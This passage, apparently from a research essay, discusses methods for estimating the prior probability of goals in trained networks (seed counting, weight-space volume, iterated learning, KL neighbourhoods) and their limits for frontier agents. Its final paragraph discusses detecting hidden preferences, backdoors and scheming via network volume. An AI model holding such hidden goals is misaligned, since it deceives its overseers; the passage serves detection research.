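No current method assigns a probability to a goal. Counting seeds gives the probability of a behaviour on chosen tests, and the volume estimator gives the probability of one network's neighbourhood. To add up all the weight settings that give a network the goal "go to the cheese", researchers would need a criterion for whether a network has that goal and a way to include regions of weight space they have not found.

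Several of these methods are too expensive for frontier agents. A developer who trains a large model once cannot compare 385 seeds, and results from small models may not carry over. Methods that need only one finished model are more practical. Iterated learning works through ordinary prompts, but it measures the prior the model uses when it interprets evidence, not the prior that training applied to the model's goals. The volume estimator can run on large networks, but its errors grow with the number of weights.

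A preference that appears only in untested situations is even harder to identify. If two goals lead to the same behaviour on every available input, there are no inputs on which to count how often each goal is learned. A KL neighbourhood has the same limitation, because two networks count as equivalent if they agree on the sampled inputs, which for Pythia were 20 passages of text.

Weight-space methods might still detect a hidden preference indirectly, if it makes the network more complex. Scherlis and Belrose found that a network trained to fail on certain images had a smaller volume than a normal network with the same architecture, even when they measured volume on training images that both networks classified equally well. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. However, a developer with a single trained agent would not know what volume to expect without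 the hidden preference.
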